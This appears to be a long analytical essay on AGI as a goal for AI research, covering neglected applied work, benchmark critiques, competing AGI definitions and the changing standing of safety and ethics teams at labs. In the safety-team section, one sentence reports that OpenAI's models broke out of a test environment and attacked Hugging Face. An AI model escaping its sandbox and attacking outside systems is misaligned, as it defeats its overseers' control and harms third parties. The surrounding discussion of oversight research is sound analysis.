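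In the same interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI to progress from helping programmers to doing research on its own. One lab researcher thought a model very good at coding would already be "almost" very good at machine learning research. A lab that holds this view has a reason to work on coding regardless of sales. Many programmers also buy coding products, so a company that cared only about profit would make coding a high priority too. Code and mathematics are also unusually easy to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which gives a model clear feedback in training.

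Automating AI research is easier to connect to the goal of AGI. A company with ordinary commercial aims would also like cheaper researchers, but it would have less reason to plan around AI systems that improve their successors. Ten of the interviewees mentioned that computing power used to serve customers can't also go to internal research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If labs come to believe this, projects that help the public may have to compete for computing power with projects that help labs build their next models.

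Academic conferences have also taken up self-improving AI. In 2026, ICML, which Wagstaff had criticised for ignoring practical problems, joined ICLR in hosting a workshop on it.

The labs have also expanded their work on science and medicine. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, which produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. In 2025 OpenAI worked with 262 doctors on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. GraphCast is close to application-driven research in the strict sense, because its developers built it for forecasting and judged it by its forecasts. HealthBench mainly tests whether a general model is also useful in medicine.

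These projects suggest that the pursuit of AGI can also bring resources to practical work. A lab with billions of dollars can afford a weather team that few universities could match. But it may choose problems that have plentiful data and impress the public. Decades of weather records are available for training, whereas there may be only a few hundred photographs of a rare crop disease in a poor country. Before this expansion, Klinger and colleagues found that companies were neglecting health research. Repeating their measurement now would be useful.

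### Attempts to reward neglected work

Conference organisers have tried to give neglected work more credit. In 2010 ICML tried a track of invited papers on applications, but nobody reviewed them, so an invitation probably carried less prestige than an ordinary acceptance. In 2021 NeurIPS began a reviewed track for datasets and benchmarks, and AAAI has a track for work with social impact. Rolnick and colleagues welcome the NeurIPS and AAAI tracks as slow but meaningful progress. They also report growing communities in materials science at NeurIPS and ICML, and in ecology at the main computer vision conferences.

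Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track rose from just under 1,000 in 2023 to about 1,800 in 2024, while submissions to the main conference grew by about a quarter. Researchers clearly respond when a prestigious conference offers credit for this work. Some would have done it anyway and submitted it elsewhere, so the increase doesn't show how much new work the track created.

A publication track meant to raise the status of data could also increase the attention paid to general models, because it combines two kinds of work with different effects. A new dataset on crop disease may help farmers, while a harder set of mathematics questions gives frontier labs another ranking to compete on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar complaint about ARC, the family of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3. They say its creators hoped to encourage a wider range of approaches, but the tests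 became another contest for high scores and drew intense press attention.

A separate track for social impact papers can leave their lower status unchanged, because a hiring committee may still count them as second best. Rolnick and colleagues hope such tracks will eventually become unnecessary. They recommend reviewers who know the application, job criteria that allow for slow data collection, and letters from experts outside computer science.

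There is little evidence on how publishing dataset work affects researchers' careers. A study could compare researchers whose papers were narrowly accepted to the NeurIPS datasets track with those whose papers were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar on average, so if the accepted group later got better jobs, acceptance probably helped. Comparing this gain with the gain from narrow acceptance to the main track would show whether employers value the two equally.

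### Separating AGI from benchmarks, profit and hardware

Most of the neglect described here is older than the recent enthusiasm for AGI. Wagstaff quotes a 1992 complaint by Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, that researchers measured accuracy on standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Wagstaff's own count covers 2011, when talking about AGI could still damage a researcher's career. Birhane and colleagues read papers published no later than 2019.

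Benchmarks can explain much of this difference in attention without reference to AGI. They let a reviewer compare two methods in minutes, whereas judging a tool for farmers requires some knowledge of farming. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that values also shape which type of model the field prefers, and re-examines the usual explanation that deep learning rose because it won the 2012 image-recognition contest. The contest provided over a million labelled pictures, which suited deep learning because it needs a lot of data. With only a few hundred pictures, the result might have been different.

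Neural networks also gained attention because GPUs, which chip makers developed for video games, happened to suit them. Sara Hooker named this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". Once neural networks began to succeed, companies built more chips and software for them, which made other methods look worse by comparison. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the idea to a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal with too little merit of its own. They argue that pursuing AGI makes this problem worse, but most of their examples, such as the long neglect of neural networks, concern incentives that would exist without that pursuit.

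The influence of the profit motive is harder to separate from that of the AGI goal. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, doesn't present AGI as its aim, but works on many of the same problems as the frontier labs. Commercial demand also seems to be behind the growth of research on systems that look up documents before answering, since businesses want a chatbot that can quote their own files correctly, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

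The sudden change after 2022 fits AGI's return to respectability and the success of language models equally well. The invented example shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. If the credit for A and B stays equal but A becomes easier, succeeding with probability n/(n + 5), researchers now move until 57 or 58 of them work on A, although the best number falls to about 37. An easier project needs fewer people, but it attracts more because each can expect a larger reward. So researchers can crowd into a method because it has started to work, even without a glamorous goal.

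The goal of AGI probably has the most influence on how much money the labs can raise and on the choice to automate AI research. Its effect on the rest of the field is less certain. A university researcher's move to language models after 2022 is weak evidence that the goal influenced them, even if their funding stayed the same, because these models had become useful for almost everything. An early move to self-improving AI would be better evidence, because in 2023 the subject had few results and people worked on it mainly for what it might lead to.

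## Is general intelligence a good goal for the field?

The fullest case against AGI as a goal for the field is a paper that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025. It describes six "traps" that keep a field from choosing its goals well: a false impression of agreement, bad science, hidden values, goals that win through luck or incentives, the use of generality to postpone decisions, and the exclusion of people and disciplines. They argue that the goal of AGI didn't create these problems but makes them worse. Showing this would require comparing AGI research with AI research that has other goals, which the paper doesn't do systematically.

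### One name for many aims

The critics' first complaint is that people talk about AGI as if they all meant the same thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that nobody really knows what an AGI would look like, and they criticise news articles that repeat claims about AGI without asking for a definition. They don't object to disagreement itself. Fairness researchers also disagree, but they now know that their definitions can conflict, and they argue about this openly.

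The ambiguity is real, since most respondents to the London survey were willing to say whether AGI was inevitable without a definition of it. There is less evidence that researchers are unaware of the ambiguity. A survey could ask them to define AGI and then to guess how their colleagues would define it. If they expected much more agreement than there was, the critics would be right about the illusion of agreement.

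A definition of AGI also has to specify which abilities matter, and the critics think that researchers often present this choice as purely technical. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by three of them, compares intelligence to health, since calling people healthy describes their bodies but also implies that their condition is good. Definitions of AGI reflect different judgments about what matters. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, whereas a test from Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Mustafa Suleyman's test requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million, so a machine could easily pass one of these two tests and fail the other.

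Critics cite Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives more weight to simpler environments, as one example of false neutrality. The formula can be applied without deciding which tasks people need, but it could count a trivial puzzle for more than nursing. The critics' argument is convincing, but it doesn't make AGI a worse goal than others. Someone who builds a tool for detecting crop disease has also made a judgement about what matters. The remedy is to state that judgement openly, which researchers can do when they define AGI.

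### Does a vague goal lead to bad science?

A researcher who hasn't specified what a system should do can present almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a 2022 paper that treated a model's ability to connect objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". They also complain that researchers explore their data and then write as if they had set out to test a hypothesis. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with three of the critics, Blili-Hamelin conceded that all the problems in this part of their paper exist independently of AGI, but said vague language makes them much worse.

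*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) offers more concrete evidence in response to a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that went viral in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the language model Llama 2 the names of places, recorded its internal activity, and used linear regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The first version of their paper claimed that such models had learned literal maps of the world, but a later version was more careful.

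Altmeyer and colleagues tried the same thing with a small neural network that they never trained. For each place they fed in its coordinates, blurred with random noise, along with other facts and many meaningless numbers. They then calculated

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀC

Here Z is the network's internal activity for each place, C is the true coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that discourages large weights. Multiplying Z by W for places left out of the calculation produced a rough map of the world, even though the network had learned nothing.

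The comparison is a little unfair because the untrained network received the coordinates as input. Llama 2 received only names, so it must have learned something about the locations from text. The experiment is a good reason not to treat such a map as a sign of AGI, but it doesn't show that the original finding was trivial.

Their experiment with birds is more persuasive. They took a model that classifies statements from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favour high interest rates, and found that its internal activity predicted inflation about as well as a simple statistical forecast. They then gave the model invented sentences about birds, including a warning that falling dove numbers might lead to "dovelation". Predicted inflation was higher for sentences about growing bird populations and lower for sentences about shrinking ones, although the effect was weaker than for sentences about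 prices. The model seemed to respond to familiar words without understanding the economy. It was a small model, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but anyone can use the same method on a larger one. Researchers should work out how a model without understanding would behave and check whether theirs behaves the same way.

Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to treat AGI as a hypothesis that needs strong evidence and to let outsiders audit their tests. They also want papers to list what each person contributed, as open-source software projects do, so that people who find errors or report negative results get credit too. This might help, because a researcher who announces a "spark" of AGI probably gains more attention than one who explains it away.

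But neither paper shows that AGI research is less rigorous than other AI research. To test this, readers could rate the methods of papers that make claims about AGI and of similar papers that don't, with the claims removed so the readers couldn't tell which was which.

### Tests that claim to cover everything

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues coin the term "generality debt" by analogy with technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. They argue that people who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for and whether it works. Margaret Mitchell, one of the critics, gave Hendrix the example of developers who train a model on newspapers, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the mixture "general" without examining what it contains. They then can't predict how the model will behave.

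Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about tests in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, then finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They compare the museum to ImageNet, the labelled pictures used in the 2012 image-recognition contest, and to GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators informally collected 30 proposals from colleagues and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a high score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

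A limited test can support a broad claim if it uses a fair sample. A poll of a thousand people can describe a whole country because the pollster can sample voters fairly. Nobody can sample cognitive tasks this way, because no list of them all exists, and GLUE's creators used the tasks that their colleagues happened to suggest. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific tasks and other methods, such as searching deliberately for failures. They set AGI aside and discuss only claims about general vision or language, but their objection applies even more strongly to a test of AGI.

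They also accept that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, who led its creation, called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. So even when researchers overstate how general a test is, it can still help a field find a better method.

It can also be sensible to postpone decisions about what a system is for. If OpenAI had needed to list every use of ChatGPT before training it, the list would have been short and mostly wrong. The company later did some of the postponed work for medicine by creating HealthBench, a benchmark for health conversations. Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure progress toward AGI, agree that tests of mental abilities can't replace tests in the setting where people will use a system. The critics are right that somebody eventually has to define a system's uses and test it for them, but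 they have no figures on how much harder this is to do late.

### Whose side does the history of neural networks support?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three main examples of a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives decide a field's goals: definitions of AGI based on economic value, competition for top benchmark scores, and the long neglect of neural networks. That neglect shows that a field can sideline a good idea for bad reasons. If something similar is happening now, the approach researchers will later wish they had funded may have few supporters today.

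The same history can also support the other side, and not only because both camps hoped for general intelligence. The critics note that industry meanwhile invested in expert systems. But these systems had specific goals, such as configuring computer orders or diagnosing infections, and companies judged them by their usefulness. This is close to what the critics recommend, and it didn't prevent the neglect of neural networks. Neural networks returned in 2012 through ImageNet, a benchmark that Raji and colleagues criticise for claiming to be general.

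The episode is a good argument for funding several methods at once, but a poor one against AGI as a goal. Researchers who share a goal can still try many methods, and researchers with different goals can all use the same fashionable method.

### Who gets a say?

The last trap is exclusion. People who will live with AI systems and experts outside computer science have little influence over those systems' goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and say that such errors persisted more than eight years later. This failure was serious, but it came from an ordinary image classifier, so it gives little reason to blame the pursuit of AGI.

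In late 2024, journalists reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter says AGI should benefit all of humanity, but the two companies chose this definition without asking anyone else. The cost of computing also gives rich companies more influence over the field's goals. That would be true of any goal that needed enormous models, but AGI seems to need them more than most.

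The evidence is mixed on whether AGI research is open to other disciplines. Salvaggio told Hendrix that people need an interest in AGI to start working on it and that the field then rewards those who accept its myths. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) was written by a team that includes an expert on human intelligence tests, an economist and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models. AGI researchers can evidently work with other disciplines. It is harder to find examples of patients, teachers or farmers helping to decide what an AGI should be able to do.

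### What the critics recommend

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more people and disciplines in choosing them. They would divide computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They accept that a single goal is sometimes necessary, for instance in responding to climate change. If the field must have one, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

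The goal of benefiting people is at least as vague as AGI. Almost every company would claim to share it, so it could create the same false impression of agreement. The critics reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true when the technology and its users are specified, so their reply depends mostly on their first recommendation.

Specific goals make success easier to judge, but they can also discourage research whose uses nobody can yet name. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 only to predict the next word in text from the web, and found that it could attempt translation and summaries without specific training for either. A team told to improve translation would have had little reason to try this. But Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-2, while working mainly on translation. General models therefore drew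 heavily on research both with and without a specific goal, which supports the recommendation to pursue many goals better than it supports giving up AGI.

### Critics who still want very capable machines

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has a different complaint. He wants AGI but thinks OpenAI has delayed it. In June 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had set back progress by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had led other companies to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement about large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet recalled that AI had perhaps a thousandth as many researchers in 2015 or 2016 but progressed faster because they explored more directions. The remark was still being quoted in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

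Chollet did not measure the delay, and results on his own tests have since given him reason to reconsider. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85% on ARC under strict limits on computing. Knoop expected this to take years. When asked whether language models would eventually master ARC as they had other benchmarks, Chollet called it "an empirical question". That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, though with far more computing than the prize allowed. GPT-6 Astra's best result on the much newer ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect, which makes it even harder to call language models a dead end.

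Chollet can fairly reply that these models differ from the language models of early 2024. He argued then that a system needed both a large memory and a deep search for new solutions, and newer models work through many possible steps before they answer. He could still be right that AI would have developed faster if OpenAI had kept publishing, since nobody can observe what would have happened. But his claim of a five-to-ten-year delay now looks exaggerated.

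*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports a similar view from Sutskever, who helped bring about this period. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. If he is right, the crowding may have been temporary, with researchers making the most of a productive method before looking for the next one.

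Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, also think that language models have crowded out alternatives (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). They would replace the goal of AGI with that of a machine that can learn to outperform people at any human task and do useful tasks that people can't, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can beat him.

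Hassabis and Musk replied on X that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points seem right, but most definitions of AGI only require a machine to match people on the tasks people do.

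The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best when averaged over every possible problem. But most of those problems are meaningless patterns that nobody will need to solve. The theorem doesn't rule out one system that is good at medicine, law and plumbing, because these fields have a lot in common, such as their use of language and their reliance on cause and effect.

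Another of LeCun's arguments has a clearer test. Suppose a language model makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step and never recovers. The chance that an answer of n steps is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a system made an average of one mistake per thousand steps and never corrected any, a 1,000-step answer would have a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-step answer would have a chance of about one in 22,000. The long mathematical proofs of 2026 show that this describes current systems poorly, because they can notice and fix mistakes, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step.

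The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is in some ways more ambitious than AGI, and they do not specify what makes a task useful. Their proposal would still set one goal for the whole field, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably object to it too.

### The case for a common goal

A common goal can help people coordinate. Someone who improves a model's memory and someone who improves its reasoning can combine their work more easily if both are trying to build the same kind of system. Goldfeder and colleagues, who worry about uniformity, accept that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum. A common goal also gives people something to prepare for. Morris and colleagues argue that a clear account of AGI would help researchers compare systems and policymakers identify the risks at each level of ability.

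They think a better definition can solve much of the problem. Theirs follows six principles. It should:

- judge what a system can do, however it does it
- require both breadth and skill
- include learning new skills but not physical work
- count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it
- use realistic tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons
- describe stages on the way to AGI as well as an end point

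Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this approach avoids giving a false impression of agreement. They also concede that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids their other objections.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in the scale. Morris and colleagues only distinguish narrow systems from general ones, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scale for making generality explicit, but notes that a laboratory wrote it and that there is no fixed procedure for revising it. A company that helps to build AGI could therefore also help to change the criteria for achieving it.

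Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They adapt human intelligence tests to ten areas, such as knowledge, reasoning and memory, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that an average over popular benchmarks might have hidden.

The total score is harder to interpret. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage would score 90%, although it couldn't remember yesterday's work. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher there. This fits a definition based on educated adults, few of whom prove major theorems, but it means the score doesn't measure progress in general. *Unsocial Intelligence* also warns that factor analysis, the statistical method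 behind much of the theory of human intelligence, can't show what causes the patterns it finds.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but their list is different. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately and include social cognition as an ability of its own. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that research definitions narrow the possible meanings of AGI without removing the ambiguity. This seems right, since each new definition is clearer than most earlier ones but researchers still have to choose between them.

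The critics also reply that the word will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it. The events of September 2026 support them. Nearly three years after Morris and colleagues published their levels, Huang and Brockman both suggested, without naming a definition, that AGI had arrived.

### What do the results of 2026 show?

Supporters of AGI can also point to general models that have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold. General models do best on problems that can be put into words or code. Specialised systems still lead in some areas, especially where the data are unusual. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes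 of proteins.

Generality may explain the proofs of 2026, but scale and a deliberate focus on mathematics could also explain them. OpenAI's team couldn't supply the expertise in fluids, so its model needed broad enough knowledge to use other people's ideas. But few others could have afforded to run so many agents, and AI companies had worked especially hard on mathematics. If generality had been the main cause, the same generation of models would probably have done better on Epoch AI's office tasks.

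Researchers could compare three models trained with the same amount of computing: a general model, a model trained mainly on mathematics, and a general model with extra mathematical training. The third would probably do best, but only a few companies have the means to test this.

In their work on the Euler equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge used general models to pursue one specific problem that they understood well. This is very close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, except that the tools came from companies that want to build AGI. A company could build a general model without that goal, simply because customers want one, but investors might not have paid for models this large without the promise of AGI.

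In 2024 Altmeyer and colleagues objected when DeepMind called AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, a milestone towards AGI. They pointed out that programs had been proving geometric theorems since the 1950s. Their objection was reasonable on the evidence they had, but DeepMind's optimism about machines doing mathematics now looks justified. Whether those machines are a step towards AGI still depends on how AGI is defined.

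The results show that pursuing AGI produces more than hype. They can't show whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere, because nobody knows what medical tools or farming projects researchers would have built instead.

### Facts and values

Several of these disputes are factual, and better evidence could settle them. Researchers could test whether papers about AGI have weaker methods than similar papers, whether specialised models beat general ones at the same cost, and whether teams with specific goals produce more useful results. Chollet's claim of a delay is also factual, but it may never be clearly settled because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

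Other disputes are about whose needs should come first, and would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a funder could pay for a specialised tool that identifies crop diseases today, or put the same money towards a general model that would do it equally well in five years, along with much else. Farmers who lose this year's harvest may reasonably want the tool now, while a patient with an untreatable illness may prefer the general model because it might help to find a treatment.

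People also disagree about whether general intelligence is worth creating. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that its value is less certain than AI researchers assume, and that research programmes and funders should have to explain why they want it. The request is fair, and supporters of AGI can answer it by naming the benefits they expect, such as faster medical research. Others can then ask whether AGI is the best way to get those benefits, which is partly a question of fact, and whether the benefits are worth the risks, which is mostly a question of values.

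The dispute over who should choose the field's goals involves both facts and values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that including more people leads to better ideas, a claim researchers can test. They also think that people have a right to influence technology that will change their lives. Someone who accepts that right would want to include them even if it slowed the research down.

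## How does the goal affect the standing of safety and ethics research?

Someone who expects AGI within ten years has good reason to admire the people trying to keep it under control, but may see work on a biased hiring tool as a minor repair to software that better models will soon replace. Belief in AGI can therefore raise the standing of safety research and lower that of ethics research, even if both prevent real harm. The gap in pay and influence between the two fields has grown, but AGI is only one of the reasons.

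### Two sets of questions

AI safety researchers mainly ask how to keep control of systems that may become more capable than people. AI ethics researchers mainly ask whom existing systems hurt, who profits from them and who decided to use them. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. A safety researcher might ask whether the system predicts medical need or has only learned to produce answers that its evaluators like. An ethics researcher might ask whether Black patients wait longer, whether anyone can appeal, and whether the hospital should have hired another nurse instead.

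Researchers disagree about where the boundary between safety and ethics research lies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include the ethics researcher's questions about the hospital. They observe that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were mostly about future catastrophes. The broader definition would encourage funders to judge each project on its merits, but a shared name wouldn't by itself give safety and ethics researchers the same salaries or access to executives.

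### How AI safety left the margins

In the early 2000s, people who worried about superintelligent machines mostly met on internet forums and at a few small organisations, such as the one that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2024 study of how this circle grew into a field, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They identify four activities that hold it together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Much of the money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A student could go from a reading group to a fellowship and then to a job without having to impress a sceptical professor.

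Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on this account and says the same culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that by building a separate intellectual world, the field escaped academia's bad habits but perhaps also gave up some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues explain how the field recruited people, but that doesn't settle whether its worries are justified, since cancer charities also pay for fellowships and prizes.

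Companies began to pay for safety research, which had depended on donations, partly because safety researchers learned to present their worries as ordinary machine learning problems. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. The next year a team that included Leike, Legg and Amodei taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better.

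OpenAI later used this technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. In a 2022 test, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot needed people who could use the technique, whether or not it believed in AGI, so some of the field's new prestige came from a useful result.

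The wider field seems to approve of safety research without knowing much about it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. The sample was small, and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so those who dislike the subject may have been less likely to respond.

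### The promise to the superalignment team

Safety research probably had its highest standing at OpenAI in July 2023, when the company announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team was to get a fifth of the company's computing power and work out within four years how to ensure that AI much smarter than people follows human intentions. OpenAI invited successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on the problem to join, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" Near the end of the announcement, OpenAI said it was already working on bias, disinformation and other present harms in other projects.

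The pledge was less generous than it sounded. A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, so it shrinks as a share when the company grows. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the share after four years would have been

20% ÷ 2⁴ = 1.25%

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. One of them said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years the promise covered, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have been on schedule, but it disbanded the team after less than a year.

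OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter and let teams ask for more in between. Its leaders routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests, according to Kahn's sources. Five of them said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the beginning. They also thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If they are right, the team had little prestige of its own and depended on one founder's, even though its subject was supposedly vital to civilisation.

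The team published one well-known experiment in December 2023. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as weak as GPT-2, to imitate people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the weaker model and typically closed about half the gap between that model's performance and its own full ability. A lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

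Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, to other teams. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for letting safety researchers work within the main research group but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority there. Altman and Brockman said they wanted more testing of models under development rather than theories about future ones. That preference is scientifically reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to release models.

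Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, where Leike led a team with much the same purpose. Although OpenAI had broken its promise to the team, its rivals still wanted the researchers, so a safety researcher who lost an argument at one lab could continue the same work at a competitor.

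### Safety teams in 2026

OpenAI has continued to reorganize its safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company broke up a team of seven meant to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and that the team's leader became "chief futurist". In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company put safety and research under one vice-president.

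In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, this happened weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team and says the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether this is still a Preparedness team.

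Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division the same month. Critics feared that the staff would lose access and independence. The move took responsibility staff further from researchers, but outsiders were also alarmed when OpenAI moved safety staff closer, so an organisation chart is evidently a poor measure of a team's standing. More useful measures would be how often a safety team has delayed a release, how much computing power it gets, and whether its members earn promotion as quickly as people who raise benchmark scores, but companies rarely publish this information.

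*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons. National news organisations cover such departures, so outsiders seem to think that safety researchers matter, but researchers who can win arguments inside a company have less need to leave it.

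### Ethics staff in companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers usually welcomed the ethics staff, but senior managers rarely gave them the authority to change a product before launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and many teams asked for advice only after training a model.

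Ethics staff relied on diplomacy. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. An intern at a company that earned money by keeping people engaged had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer in the law or in research. Frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the friendships the staff depended on.

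Because companies had no reliable procedure for handling ethical problems, the risk fell on whoever raised them. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups were more likely to face this risk, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google called her departure a resignation, but she says the company fired her. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with her.

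Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to talk because of confidentiality agreements or other worries. The study may therefore have missed some of the worst cases. It may also have missed staff who were content and saw no reason to spend an hour discussing obstacles.

Several companies then cut their ethics teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics group in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven, and the company closed it in early 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to generative AI.

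The Microsoft case has the clearest link to the pursuit of AGI. Platformer reported that an executive told the team the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". But a company that only wanted to sell a chatbot before Google did would have felt the same pressure. Twitter was cutting costs everywhere. And the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly described habits that companies had formed before ChatGPT, when talk of AGI was still slightly embarrassing. The goal of AGI may have further weakened ethics teams that were already weak.

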